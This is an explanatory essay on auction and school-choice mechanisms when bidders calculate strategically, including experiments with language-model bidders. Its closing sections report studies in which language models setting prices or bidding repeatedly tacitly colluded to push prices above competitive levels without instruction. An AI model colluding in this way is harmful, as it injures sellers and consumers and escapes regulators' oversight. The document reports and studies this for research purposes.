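Common control also removes the information barrier, because a company that bids for several clients must know all their values. In the auction where the winner pays half the winning report, the seller receives an average of 33 dollars if Ann and Bo report honestly and their values are drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 dollars. If they hired the same service, it could report 1 dollar for whichever of them had the higher value and zero for the other, and the seller would receive 50 cents.

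## Outcomes when some or all bidders manipulate

A rule that rewards lying can still produce good outcomes. If every bidder expects the others to lie and adjusts for it, the goods may go to the same bidders as they would under honest reporting. Whether this happens depends on the rule and on whether all bidders make this adjustment or only some do.

### Shading in a first-price auction

Suppose Ann and Bo bid for a painting in a first-price auction, and each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If Bo bids half his value, his bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1/2, so Ann wins with probability 2b if she bids b. If her value is v, her expected gain is 2b × (v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. Bo faces the same problem, so both bidding half their values is an equilibrium.

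The bidder with the higher value still bids more and gets the painting. The higher value averages 2/3 and the seller receives half of it, so average revenue is 1/3. In a second-price auction with honest bids, the seller receives the lower value, which also averages 1/3.

The two figures agree because a bidder's expected gain depends only on how likely she is to win at each value she might have. A bidder with a value of 0.51 could copy the bid of a bidder with a value of 0.50. She would then win just as often, half the time, and gain 0.01 more whenever she won. In equilibrium her expected gain must therefore be about 0.005 higher. Adding up these steps from a value of zero gives an expected gain of v²/2 for a bidder with value v. Any two auctions that give the painting to the same people therefore leave bidders with the same expected gains and the seller, who gets the rest of the painting's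 value, with the same expected revenue.

This result is *revenue equivalence*. It holds when bidders care only about their expected profit, have private and independent values, and play an equilibrium. The two auctions must also award the goods in the same way, and a bidder with the lowest possible value must expect the same gain in both, usually zero. Under these assumptions, a seller who expects superhuman bidders loses no revenue on average by choosing a first-price auction, even though every bidder in it misstates its value.

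Identical awards are hard to guarantee when the bidders differ. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the weaker bidder's value is uniform from $0 to $66.67 and the stronger bidder's is uniform from $0 to $133.33. In a first-price auction, the weaker bidder shades its bid less because it faces stronger competition. In equilibrium, it bids about $32 when its value is $55, while the stronger bidder bids about $30 when its value is $70. The item then goes to the bidder who values it less, even though both bid optimally.

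In this example, the seller earns an average of $30.60 per item in the first-price auction, compared with $27.78 in a second-price auction. The total benefit to the seller and bidders is slightly lower, because the item is worth an average of $70.84 to the winner instead of $72.22.

### Demand reduction in equilibrium

The uniform-price auction can do much worse. Ausubel and colleagues consider two bidders and two identical units. Each bidder values both units equally, at an amount drawn uniformly from $0 to $100. In one equilibrium, each bids its true value for one unit and zero for the other. The price is the highest rejected bid, which is zero, so each bidder gets one unit for free.

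Neither bidder gains by raising its second bid. As in the earlier two-unit example, a higher second bid makes the bidder more likely to win a second unit but can raise the price it pays for the first. Here, the loss from the higher price outweighs the gain from the better chance of a second unit for every value below 100 dollars.

The table gives averages in dollars. A pay-as-bid auction, in which winners pay their own bids, appears for comparison.

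| Auction | Revenue | Total value of the two units to the winners | Gain per bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey, honest bids | 66.67 | 133.33 | 33.33 |
| Pay-as-bid, equilibrium | 66.67 | 133.33 | 33.33 |
| Uniform-price, both honest | 66.67 | 133.33 | 33.33 |
| Uniform-price, both reduce demand | 0 | 100.00 | 50.00 |

Demand reduction cuts the seller's revenue to zero. It also loses a quarter of the value, because the bidder who values the units less always gets one of them.

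Honest bidding is also an equilibrium here. If Bo bids 40 dollars for each unit and Ann bids for only one, Bo wins the other and his second bid still sets the price at 40, so Ann saves nothing. But a bidder with value v gains v when both reduce demand and only v²/100 on average when both are honest, so both prefer demand reduction whatever their values. Superhuman bidders could work this out without communicating, but they might not trust each other to act on it.

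The honest equilibrium is also fragile, because it disappears if a bidder values the second unit even slightly less than the first. Suppose Ann values her first unit at 50 dollars and her second at 45, and Bo values his first at 48. If both bid honestly, each wins one unit and Ann's own second bid sets the price, so she has a reason to lower it. Ausubel and colleagues show that the zero-revenue outcome is then the only equilibrium in which both bidders use the same strategy and never bid less when their values are higher.

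Their main theorem covers larger auctions in which each bidder values every unit equally up to some limit. An efficient equilibrium exists only if all bidders have the same limit and the supply is a whole multiple of it. (If a unit's value to one bidder depends on what other bidders know, the theorem requires further symmetry.) American Treasury auctions cap a bidder's total position at 35 percent of an issue. If every bidder wants that much, the two highest bidders take 70 percent and the third gets the remaining 30. The highest rejected bid is then the third bidder's own bid for the last 5 percent, so that bidder gains by lowering it. With a cap of 25 percent, four bidders would take the whole issue, and a bidder who won nothing would set the price.

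Real Treasury auctions are more complicated than this, but the concern is also practical. The top five bidders win nearly half of a typical issue. According to Ausubel and colleagues, the Treasury adopted uniform pricing for all its marketable securities in 1998 partly because officials wrongly extended a result about single-item auctions.

Human bidders reduce demand too. Ausubel and colleagues cite evidence of this from laboratory experiments, online auctions, and a field experiment with sports cards, where the effect shrank but didn't vanish as more bidders took part. These findings fit poorly with the claim that people overlook demand reduction because it is not an obvious manipulation, and with Archbold and colleagues' report of little cheating in such auctions.

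Even very capable bidders may not settle on one of these equilibria. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) note that computing equilibrium strategies in auctions of several units is typically intractable, even when all bidders start from the same beliefs. A superhuman bidder would still have to guess how its rivals turn values into bids. If Ann reduces her demand and Bo unexpectedly bids honestly, she may win one unit when an honest bid would have won her both at the same price.

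### The Boston mechanism when every family calculates

Under the Boston mechanism, a student can lose a seat at her second-choice school to someone with lower priority who ranked it first. This does not happen when all families know everyone's preferences and priorities and play best replies to one another. Ergin and Sönmez prove in *Games of School Choice under the Boston Mechanism* that the equilibrium outcomes are then exactly the stable matchings under the true preferences.

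If an outcome is not stable, some student prefers another school that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority than hers. She could have got in by ranking that school first, so the lists were not an equilibrium. Conversely, if every student ranks her assigned school in some stable matching first, the procedure ends in one round with that matching. No student can gain by changing her list, because every school she prefers has filled up with first-round applicants who have priority over her.

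Deferred acceptance (DA) gives every student the best school they can get in any stable matching, so no student does better in an equilibrium of the Boston mechanism than under DA with honest lists, and some may do worse. Suppose Ada prefers X and Ben prefers Y, but X gives priority to Ben and Y to Ada. If both play safe under the Boston mechanism, Ada ranks Y first, Ben ranks X first, and each gets their second choice. Neither can do better by changing only their own list, because the other has priority at the school they want. With honest lists, DA would give both students their first choice.

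Bad equilibria like this seem to be rare. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) looked for multiple stable matchings in two years of Boston admissions after the city switched to DA. The main entry grade, with more than 2,800 students, had only one stable matching each year. Sixth grade had two each year, which differed for two students in one year and three in the other. This is because families tend to prefer schools that are nearby or that a sibling attends, and children tend to have priority at those same schools.

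Like Dur and Morrill's theorem about EADA, this one assumes that participants know far more about each other than a superhuman bidder does. In practice, a family that ranks a safe school first may later learn that its favourite had an empty seat, which can't happen in a stable matching.

Uncertainty can also make the Boston mechanism better than DA. Suppose three students all rank X, Y, Z, each school has one seat, and a lottery held after they submit their lists decides every priority. X is worth 10 to each of them and Z is worth nothing. Y is worth 3 to two of the students and 6 to the third. Under DA, each student has an equal chance of each school, so the first two expect 4.33 and the third expects 5.33. Under Boston, the third student does best by ranking Y first, which guarantees her 6. The other two then each have an even chance of getting X, so they expect 5. All three are better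 off because the student who values Y most no longer competes for X. Under DA, she cannot give up her chance at X in exchange for a guaranteed seat at Y.

### When only some bidders calculate

A bidder who always bids truthfully in a first-price auction never gains anything, and an equilibrium analysis of equally capable bidders doesn't cover this case. The table gives average results for Ann and Bo when their values are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In the middle row, Ann knows that Bo bids truthfully.

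| Who calculates | Ann's gain | Bo's gain | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Ann only | 0.08 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Both | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

If Bo also gets good bidding software, Ann's gain doubles, because a rival who shades his bids is easier to beat. Both improvements come out of the seller's revenue. Ann therefore has an incentive to share her software with Bo.

School seats are different, because a student who gets a better seat often takes it from another student. In one example, schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. Ada and Ben rank them X, Y, Z, and Cleo ranks them Y, Z, X. X gives Ada priority over Ben, and Y gives Ben priority over Cleo.

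| Rule and lists | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, all honest | X (first choice) | Z (third) | Y (first) |
| Boston, Ben ranks Y first | X (first choice) | Y (second) | Z (second) |
| DA, all honest | X (first choice) | Y (second) | Z (second) |

If everyone is honest under Boston, Ben loses X to Ada in the first round, and Cleo already has the seat at Y when he applies there. If he ranks Y first, he gets the seat because he has higher priority there than Cleo. Under DA, he gets the same seat by ranking honestly, because Cleo's place at Y is only provisional. Cleo is also honest in the first row, but she benefits from Ben's honesty.

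Pathak and Sönmez generalise this example. They divide students into *sincere* ones, who always submit their true lists, and *sophisticated* ones, who play best replies. They prove that the equilibrium outcomes of the Boston mechanism are the stable matchings of a market with altered priorities. Each school's altered order starts with a group made up of all the sophisticated students and the sincere students who rank that school first. The sincere students who rank it second come next, then those who rank it third, and so on. Within each group, students keep their original priority order. If Ben is sincere, he drops behind Cleo at Y, because Y is her first choice and his second.

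In the equilibrium that is best for the sophisticated students, each of them does at least as well as under DA. Each sincere student gets the same school in every equilibrium, and that school may be better or worse than the one she gets under DA. She loses priority to sophisticated students at every school except her first choice, but she can gain priority at a school over other sincere students who rank it lower than she does.

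Pathak and Sönmez also find that when one more family becomes sophisticated, it does at least as well as before. The families who were already sophisticated do no better and may do worse, so unlike Ann, they have no reason to help others become sophisticated.

This fits what happened in Boston. The West Zone Parents Group, which had about 180 members, advised parents to rank a popular school first and a less popular "safe" one second, or to rank an undersubscribed school they liked first. Nearly 20 percent of students in the city instead ranked oversubscribed schools first and second, and 27 percent of those students got none of the schools they had listed. When the city proposed to switch to DA in 2005, officials argued that a strategy-proof rule would protect parents who didn't strategise well. The leader of the parents' group testified against the change and asked for more resources to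 help parents choose. Ergin and Sönmez's theorem suggests that the group should have welcomed the change if all families had been sophisticated.

Some later theory suggests that sincere families do not always lose out under Boston. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) studies large random markets with coarse priorities, in which many students have equal claims on a school. It finds that many sincere students and many strategic ones prefer Boston to DA, while many of each prefer DA. Some groups may benefit from being sincere if others know that they are. A plausible reason is that rivals who are certain a family will apply to a particular school first may apply elsewhere.

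### Login records in Wake County

To measure the harm, a researcher has to know which families were strategising, and their lists alone don't reveal it. *Identifying the Harm of Manipulable School-Choice Mechanisms* (Dur, Hammond and Morrill, 2018) uses logins as an indirect measure in Wake County, North Carolina, where the school system used the Boston mechanism for its magnet schools. Families had two weeks to submit a list online and could change it as often as they liked. At each visit, the website showed how many students currently ranked each school first. This gave families a reason to log in again if they wanted to react to the competition, but a family reporting its true preferences needed to log in only once.

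Dur and colleagues classed students with more than one login as sophisticated and the rest as sincere. Sophisticated students, about 63 percent of the total, were 9.6 percentage points more likely than sincere students to get one of the schools they had listed. They did so by avoiding oversubscribed schools, and some removed popular schools from the top of their lists as the deadline approached.

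The measure is rough because someone can strategise in a single visit, and a nervous but honest parent may log in every day. The *Supplemental Appendix to “Identifying the Harm of Manipulable School-Choice Mechanisms”* tries other definitions. The main estimates come from roughly 600 applicants who had some priority but no guaranteed seat.

| Students counted as sophisticated | Advantage in getting a listed school (percentage points) |
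|---|---|
| More than one visit, main definition | 9.6 |
| More than one visit, merging activity less than an hour apart | 7.8 |
| More than one visit, merging activity less than six hours apart | 7.0 |
| More than one visit, leaving out students whose only visit was in the last two days | 10.7 |
| More than four visits, compared with one | 13.9 |

The advantage doesn't rise steadily with the number of visits. Students with exactly four visits did hardly better than those with one, though the estimate for that small group is imprecise. The researchers accounted for priority, background and postal area, but families who return to the website may differ in other ways that couldn't be observed, so strategising may not have caused the whole difference.

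Sophisticated students' 9.6-point advantage in getting a seat at a listed school also doesn't show how much better off they were. Those who got a place were less likely to be at a heavily oversubscribed school, so part of the advantage may have come from giving up on the schools they liked best.

### What widely available AI advice might change

None of these studies observed families with AI advisers, so the predictions here are inferences from the theory and from how people have behaved.

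If every family had equally good advice and enough information, the difference between sincere and sophisticated students would disappear. Ergin and Sönmez's theorem would then apply, at least approximately where priorities are strict, and Ben would get Y under Boston, as he does under DA. Boston would reach roughly the outcome that DA produces from honest lists, but in a more complicated way. Opposition to DA might also weaken, since no family would have an advantage to defend.

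While advice is spreading, the families without it could fall further behind. A student who lives next to Y and truthfully ranks it second already loses her priority there to every sophisticated student who ranks it first, and each new user of an adviser could become another such student. Any one family could still gain or lose, because a student who takes a seat at Y may free one at another school. Existing users would have no incentive to help the rest, and a company that sold advice could charge more by limiting its number of customers.

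Free advice would still be unequal if some systems had better records of past admissions or watched the competition more closely. On a website like Wake County's, a program could check the first-choice counts every minute and change its client's list just before the deadline. If many programs did this, a parent who checked the counts by hand earlier would learn little about the final ones. A district could avoid this by hiding the counts, but families would then have to rely on older data, which would favour whoever had collected the most.

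Even if every family used the same program, differences in wealth would still affect its advice. Suppose school X is worth 10 to a family and admits 40 percent of those who rank it first. School Y is worth 6 and is certain if ranked first, but a family that ranks X first and isn't admitted ends up at a school worth nothing. Ranking X first is then worth 4 on average, so the program recommends ranking Y first. For a wealthier family that can fall back on a private school worth 5, ranking X first is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 on average, so the program recommends X.

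*Centralized School Choice with Unequal Outside Options* studies this advantage. In its model, students always prefer a switch from a strategy-proof rule to a manipulable one if and only if they have an outside option. Data from a district that moved from the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance fit the theory. Under the Boston mechanism, students with an outside option were more likely than those without one to list popular, highly rated schools, and the gap disappeared after the district adopted deferred acceptance.

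Outside options may also account for part of the Wake County result. Among applicants who got none of their listed schools, 18.7 percent of the sophisticated students left the school system, compared with 13.9 percent of the sincere ones. The data don't distinguish students who left for a private or charter school from those who moved away. But if the families who logged in repeatedly also had better alternatives, an adviser who taught the other families when to gamble would not make gambling any safer for them.

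## Experiments with AI bidders

By definition, the superhuman bidder knows the rules of the auction and can compute the outcome of any bid, whereas a language model must first work out the rules from a written description. Researchers have run auctions and matching markets with only language models as participants. The best models tested bid almost perfectly in some auctions, while other models made mistakes that the superhuman bidder never makes. Developers have since released more capable models, so the errors reported here are specific to the models tested and don't show the limits of what AI can do.

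### Sealed bids and clocks

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran more than 1,000 auctions with five models and updated the results in September 2026. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that answer without extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, which reasons at length before answering, and Llama-3-8B is a small model. In the standard set-up, three copies of one model each bid once for a single item, with instructions to maximise their own expected profit.

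The auctions used three kinds of value. Private values were independent draws from 0 to 49 dollars. Each affiliated value was the sum of a number shared by the whole group and a private number, as in Li's experiment. In the common-value auctions, the item was worth the same to everyone, but each bidder saw only a noisy estimate of its worth.

The table gives the average gap between the actual bid and the theoretical one, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures are approximate because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from summary statistics in older experiments. The common-value rows use a benchmark based on profits, so they are comparable with each other but not with the rows above. A dash means the model had only two usable bids or none.

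| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Second-price, affiliated values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Clock showing exits, affiliated values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – |
| Clock hiding exits, affiliated values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – |
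| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 |

Like people, the three large non-reasoning models bid more accurately in a clock auction than in its sealed-bid version. But GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid too little in second-price auctions, whereas people mostly bid too much. Llama-3-8B missed the theoretical bid by more than 50 percent in both private-value and affiliated second-price auctions, and there were too few of its clock bids to judge their accuracy.

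GPT-5-mini's bids were close to the theoretical ones in all three sealed-bid auctions with private or affiliated values. In the clock auctions it stated the dominant strategy correctly but did not follow the required price-by-price format, so the researchers had no bids to record. An auctioneer could avoid this problem by accepting a maximum price and letting software run the clock, but the auction would then be a sealed-bid auction, which is not obviously strategy-proof.

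GPT-5-mini's first-price result was easier to achieve than it looks. With three bidders and uniform private values, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of one's value. This is also the best reply if both rivals bid any fixed fraction of their values that is at least two thirds, including their full values. A bidder who knows the textbook formula can therefore do well here without predicting how its rivals will bid, which is the hard part of most real first-price auctions.

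GPT-5-mini did worse in the common-value auctions. The winner of such an auction learns that the others probably saw lower estimates, so its own estimate was probably too high. Bidders who ignore this tend to pay too much, which is known as the *winner's curse*. Even the second-price rule has no dominant strategy here, because the right bid depends on what the other bids reveal about the item's value. A superhuman bidder with correct beliefs about its rivals' bidding would account for this exactly. Based on 30 bids in each format, GPT-5-mini did better than people but was still far from the benchmark.

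Shah and colleagues also kept the sealed-bid auction and changed only its description. They told the models to think of a bid as the price at which they would automatically drop out of a rising clock auction. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8 to 6.2 percent and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, but Gemini's rose from 5.0 to 9.3 percent. Shah and colleagues point out that Gemini had the least room to improve because it had been the most accurate of the three. That would explain an unchanged error, but not a larger one. Claude's improvement is also doubtful, since the share of its bids within 2 percent of its value fell from 28 to 7 percent.

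### What the older models wrote and what they bid

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) looked more closely at why the clock helps. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, chosen because they still made enough errors to study. Three bidders with private values from $0 to $49 played either a sealed-bid second-price auction or a clock auction that hid rivals' exits. The table shows the average difference in dollars between bid and value.

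| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Claude's sealed bids were typically about 2 dollars above or below its value. They look accurate in these averages because the high and low bids cancel out.

Each bidder wrote a short plan before it acted. In the sealed-bid auction, the most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only in a first-price auction. GPT-4o hardly adjusted to the payment rule. It planned to bid below its value in 66 percent of first-price auctions, 68 percent of second-price auctions and 60 percent of third-price auctions. Its bids averaged between 82 and 88 percent of its value in all three formats, although the equilibrium bid in a third-price auction is above the bidder's value.

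A clock auction leaves less room for this habit, because the bidder never has to name an amount. No bidder stayed in much beyond its value, and losing bidders left within about a dollar of it on average. Whether a model could put the strategy into words made little difference. Claude's average error was 27 cents when its plan included the rule of staying in until the price reached its value, and 43 cents when it didn't.

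Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed-bid auction but added advice to the prompt. They tried twenty additions and rewordings, and the table shows the average size of the error in dollars for five of them, across all four models.

| Text added to the prompt | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| The two outcomes, winning at the second-highest bid or losing and paying nothing | 3.20 | 1.29 |
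| A statement that the bid decides whether one wins, not what one pays | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| An instruction to consider the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| A question about what the other bidders will do | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| An instruction to be averse to risk | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The two additions that clearly improved the bids gave the models a useful fact about the auction. Asking the models to think more about rivals made the bids worse, as one might expect if they second-guess a dominant strategy. The instruction in the third row is relevant to obvious dominance, which rests on a comparison involving worst cases. With that instruction, the share of plans that discussed the worst case rose from 2 to 43 percent, but the bids barely changed.

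The evidence for the two successful additions is moderately strong. Both effects are statistically significant when treated as comparisons the researchers had singled out, but they fall just short of the usual threshold after correction for all twenty tests. About 40 percent of the sealed-bid plans exactly duplicated other plans, so the thousands of plans provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

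The same four models submitted ranked lists under deferred acceptance (DA), with four students and four schools. On average, they put 4.2 percent of school pairs in the wrong order. When the prompt explained that a rejection only sends a student on to her next choice, the figure fell to 0.2 percent. Asking the models to think one rejection ahead raised it to 7.8 percent, and asking what the other students expected the model to do raised it to 9.1 percent.

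Zhu and colleagues also chose school priorities without cycles so they could run an obviously strategy-proof version of DA, in which students answer yes-or-no questions about one school at a time. To their knowledge, nobody had tried such a version with people or models before. GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors in it, while Gemma answered wrongly in 1.4 percent of its decisions and Claude in 8.2 percent. In most of its errors, Claude answered "no" when asked whether its favourite remaining school was its favourite. Error rates per question and per pair of schools measure different things, so these results don't show whether the question-by-question version was easier.

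### The same auction in different words

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether simplicity matters only for weak bidders, as the results from the four older models might suggest. Under the ordinary description of a second-price auction, the newer models' average error was 3 cents. Their plans often contained a formal argument that honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Such an argument was the main content of 55 percent of GPT-5's plans and 43 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's, compared with at most 1.2 percent for any of the older models.

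In one variant of the prompt, the researchers reworded the payment rule without changing the auction. The ordinary wording is that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the new wording, each bidder has a "price to win", equal to the highest bid by anybody else, and a bidder who bids more than this price wins the item and pays that price.

| Model | Average error, ordinary text | Average error, "price to win" text |
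|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.12 | $2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.00 | $8.70 |

Claude Sonnet 5 mistook the auction for a first-price auction. It correctly derived the equilibrium for that format, in which each of three bidders bids two thirds of its value, and bid accordingly. The average value was $24.50, so bidding a third below value every time would produce an average error of about $8.20. The actual error was so close to this that the model must have made the same mistake in nearly every auction.

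If one bidder misreads the rule in this way while two rivals bid honestly, it loses about 26 percent of its expected profit, because it sometimes fails to win the item at a price below its own valuation. If all three bidders are copies of the same model and make this mistake, the bidder with the highest value still wins, but the seller's average revenue falls by a third, from about 24.50 to 16.30 dollars, and the winner keeps the difference. The shared mistake thus has the same effect as an agreement to hold bids down, even though the bidders made no such agreement.

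This result complicates the claim that capable bidders don't need simple mechanisms. The claim is true of the superhuman bidder, which knows the rules by definition. Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned without difficulty but solved the wrong problem. Its exact honesty under the ordinary text did not predict how it would bid under a different one. A buyer could therefore test bidding software thoroughly on one auction house's rules and still be surprised by how it bids under another's.

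Obvious strategy-proofness was not designed for this kind of mistake. Li's theorem concerns pairs of games in which each action has the same possible outcomes in both. First-price and second-price auctions are not such a pair, because only in a second-price auction can the winner pay less than her bid. A clock auction may still help in practice, because the bidder sees the current price and decides only whether to stay in, which leaves less of the payment rule to interpret.

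But bidding in a clock auction also depends on the prompt's wording. When the prompt described independent private values, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped out an average of 49 cents from its value, or about one clock step. When the prompt described affiliated values, the average rose to $2.12, even though staying until the price reached its value was still the right strategy. A different rewording caused the error in the sealed-bid auction, so we can't infer from these two results how much a clock would have reduced that error.

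An easier precaution is for the auctioneer to test a draft of the rules on several models before a sale. The ordinary text worked for all four of the stronger models. The owner of a bidding program could also give it the payment rule as a formula or as code, which would be harder to misread.

### Ranked lists and unprofitable lies

Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under five matching rules: DA, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA), the Boston mechanism, random serial dictatorship and top trading cycles. The models reported more truthfully than people under both DA and EADA. Each trial had five applicants and five places. The researchers combined five sets of preferences with three cover stories, about jobs, high schools and nurseries, and ran 100 trials of each combination for each model and rule, for a total of 15,000 trials and 75,000 submitted lists.

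Three of the five sets of preferences came from Cerrone and colleagues' experiment with people. In two of the five, an applicant could gain by lying under EADA. The models were more truthful than people under EADA. Hoshino and colleagues had predicted the opposite in a public preregistration because they thought the models would be more strategic. They put the rates of truth-telling in Cerrone and colleagues' experiment at 65 to 70 percent under EADA and 45 to 55 percent under DA. They also cite a review of DA experiments in which human truth-telling ranged from 30 to 70 percent.

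However, the models were not always more truthful under top trading cycles than under EADA, even though nobody can gain by lying under top trading cycles. In some experiments, human participants have mostly told the truth under top trading cycles, at rates of 87 to 96 percent in one and 56 to 72 percent in another.

In the table, an assignment is *efficient* if no applicant could do better without another doing worse. If every applicant reports honestly, each rule always produces the result in the third column, so any shortfall in the last column must come from false lists.

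| Rule | Can a lie be profitable? | Result of honest lists | How often the models' lists produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | No | Stable | At least 86% of trials in every setting |
| Random serial dictatorship | No | Efficient | At least 99% in every setting |
| Top trading cycles | No | Efficient | Mostly 80–100%, but below 50% in some job markets |
| EADA | In two of the five sets of preferences | Efficient | Mostly 60–100% |

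In markets where top trading cycles fell below 50 percent, more than half the trials must have contained at least one false list out of five, so at least one list in ten was false. None of those lies could have helped the applicant who told it. The share of false lists may be much higher, because many lies leave the assignment unchanged. The parents in Freer and colleagues' experiment also often lied when they had no prospect of gain.

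The models still did better with the rules than without them. Without them, the models negotiated in ordinary language for up to 30 rounds. When partners were drawn at random, they reached a stable matching in at most 60 percent of trials. The rate was higher when applicants could choose whom to approach, but it usually stayed below 70 percent.

The experiment has limited implications for superhuman applicants because every model knew everyone's preferences and priorities. A superhuman applicant with that knowledge could have run EADA on all 120 possible rankings of five schools, assuming the others were honest, and submitted the one that got it the best school. In the two manipulable sets of preferences, the applicant who could gain by lying would have found out how. We would therefore most expect a capable strategist to lie when it has complete information.

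Second, Hoshino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning effort set to "none", the default, so it submitted lists without much reasoning. It might have been truthful simply because it copied the preferences it was given. Its truthfulness is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with time to search for a better list, and even weaker evidence about what a model would do if it could run the matching procedure as a program.

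### Whether a model uses the lies it finds

The argument that superhuman bidders defeat non-obviously manipulable rules assumes that a bidder will use any profitable lie it finds. The experiments support this in one case: GPT-5-mini, instructed to maximise expected profit, bid below its value in first-price auctions almost exactly as theory recommends. But bidders in a first-price auction are expected to do this, and a bid there is an offer rather than a statement of what the item is worth. A school application that asks a family to rank schools in order of preference is closer to a request for the truth. A model that its developer has trained to avoid deception might bid below its value but refuse to submit a false ranking, and none of these experiments tests for that difference.

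A model that reports its values honestly may be unwilling to lie, or it may not see that lying would raise its profit. Researchers could distinguish these explanations using the earlier two-unit uniform-price auction, in the case where bidding zero for the second unit doubles bidder A's expected profit. They could give one group of models only the rules, explain to a second group how the second bid affects the price, and let a third run simulations. A model that was honest in the first group but reduced its demand in the other two would have been honest only because it didn't know that lying was profitable. A model that stayed honest in all three would be unwilling to lie, at least under those instructions. Researchers could also tell a fourth group that the client wants its true values reported, to test whether models put the client's wishes ahead of profit.

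Experiments show that instructions about the client can have large effects on AI bidders, sometimes unhelpful ones. A bidder's attitude to risk should make no difference in a second-price auction with private values, where bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that the older models bid further from their values when told to be averse to risk. Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid by an average of $8.40 when told to seek risk. Under DA, the instruction to avoid risk raised the share of wrongly ordered school pairs from 4.2 to about 19 percent, so a client who described herself to such a model as cautious would have received a worse list.

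Models can also adopt strategies that their instructions don't mention. Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of eBay in which bidders could raise their maximum bids until the auction closed. When the closing time was fixed, the winner placed its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. This happened in only 2 of 30 auctions when a late bid could extend the auction. Human bidders also bid late more often on eBay, where the closing time was fixed, than on the early Amazon auction site, where late bids extended the auction. The effect on the seller is the same whether the models inferred the advantage of bidding late or learned it from descriptions of eBay.

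Earlier evidence on repeated play is more troubling for sellers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for competing firms over many periods. The prompts told each model to maximise its firm's long-term profit, without suggesting cooperation or revealing that the competitor was also software. The models could communicate only through their prices. Prices still rose quickly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues report similar results for first-price auctions, where bidders gain at the seller's expense by keeping their bids low. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the pricing result also holds for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning effort.

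If bidders meet repeatedly, each can hold back because it expects an aggressive bid now to provoke aggressive bids later. This is different from misreading a rule or telling a single profitable lie. It is not covered by guarantees that apply to one auction at a time, including the protection that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms give against coalitions.

Small differences in the prompt changed how far prices rose. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. A client could easily write either sentence without thinking about collusion.

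It is unclear how much an auctioneer or regulator could learn from a model's explanations. Fish and colleagues stopped some sessions, replaced a model's written reasoning with text that recommended avoiding a price war, and let the model continue. It then set substantially higher prices, which suggests that the written reasoning affects what a model does. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, by contrast, the prompt additions that most improved the bids hardly changed how the models explained them. When one of the older models named an amount in its plan, though, it almost always bid close to that amount.

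Clients may want to forbid manipulation for reputational or legal reasons. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." In their experiments, models colluded even when the prompt did not mention collusion, so a client who wants to avoid it would have to check how its software behaves against other software over many rounds.
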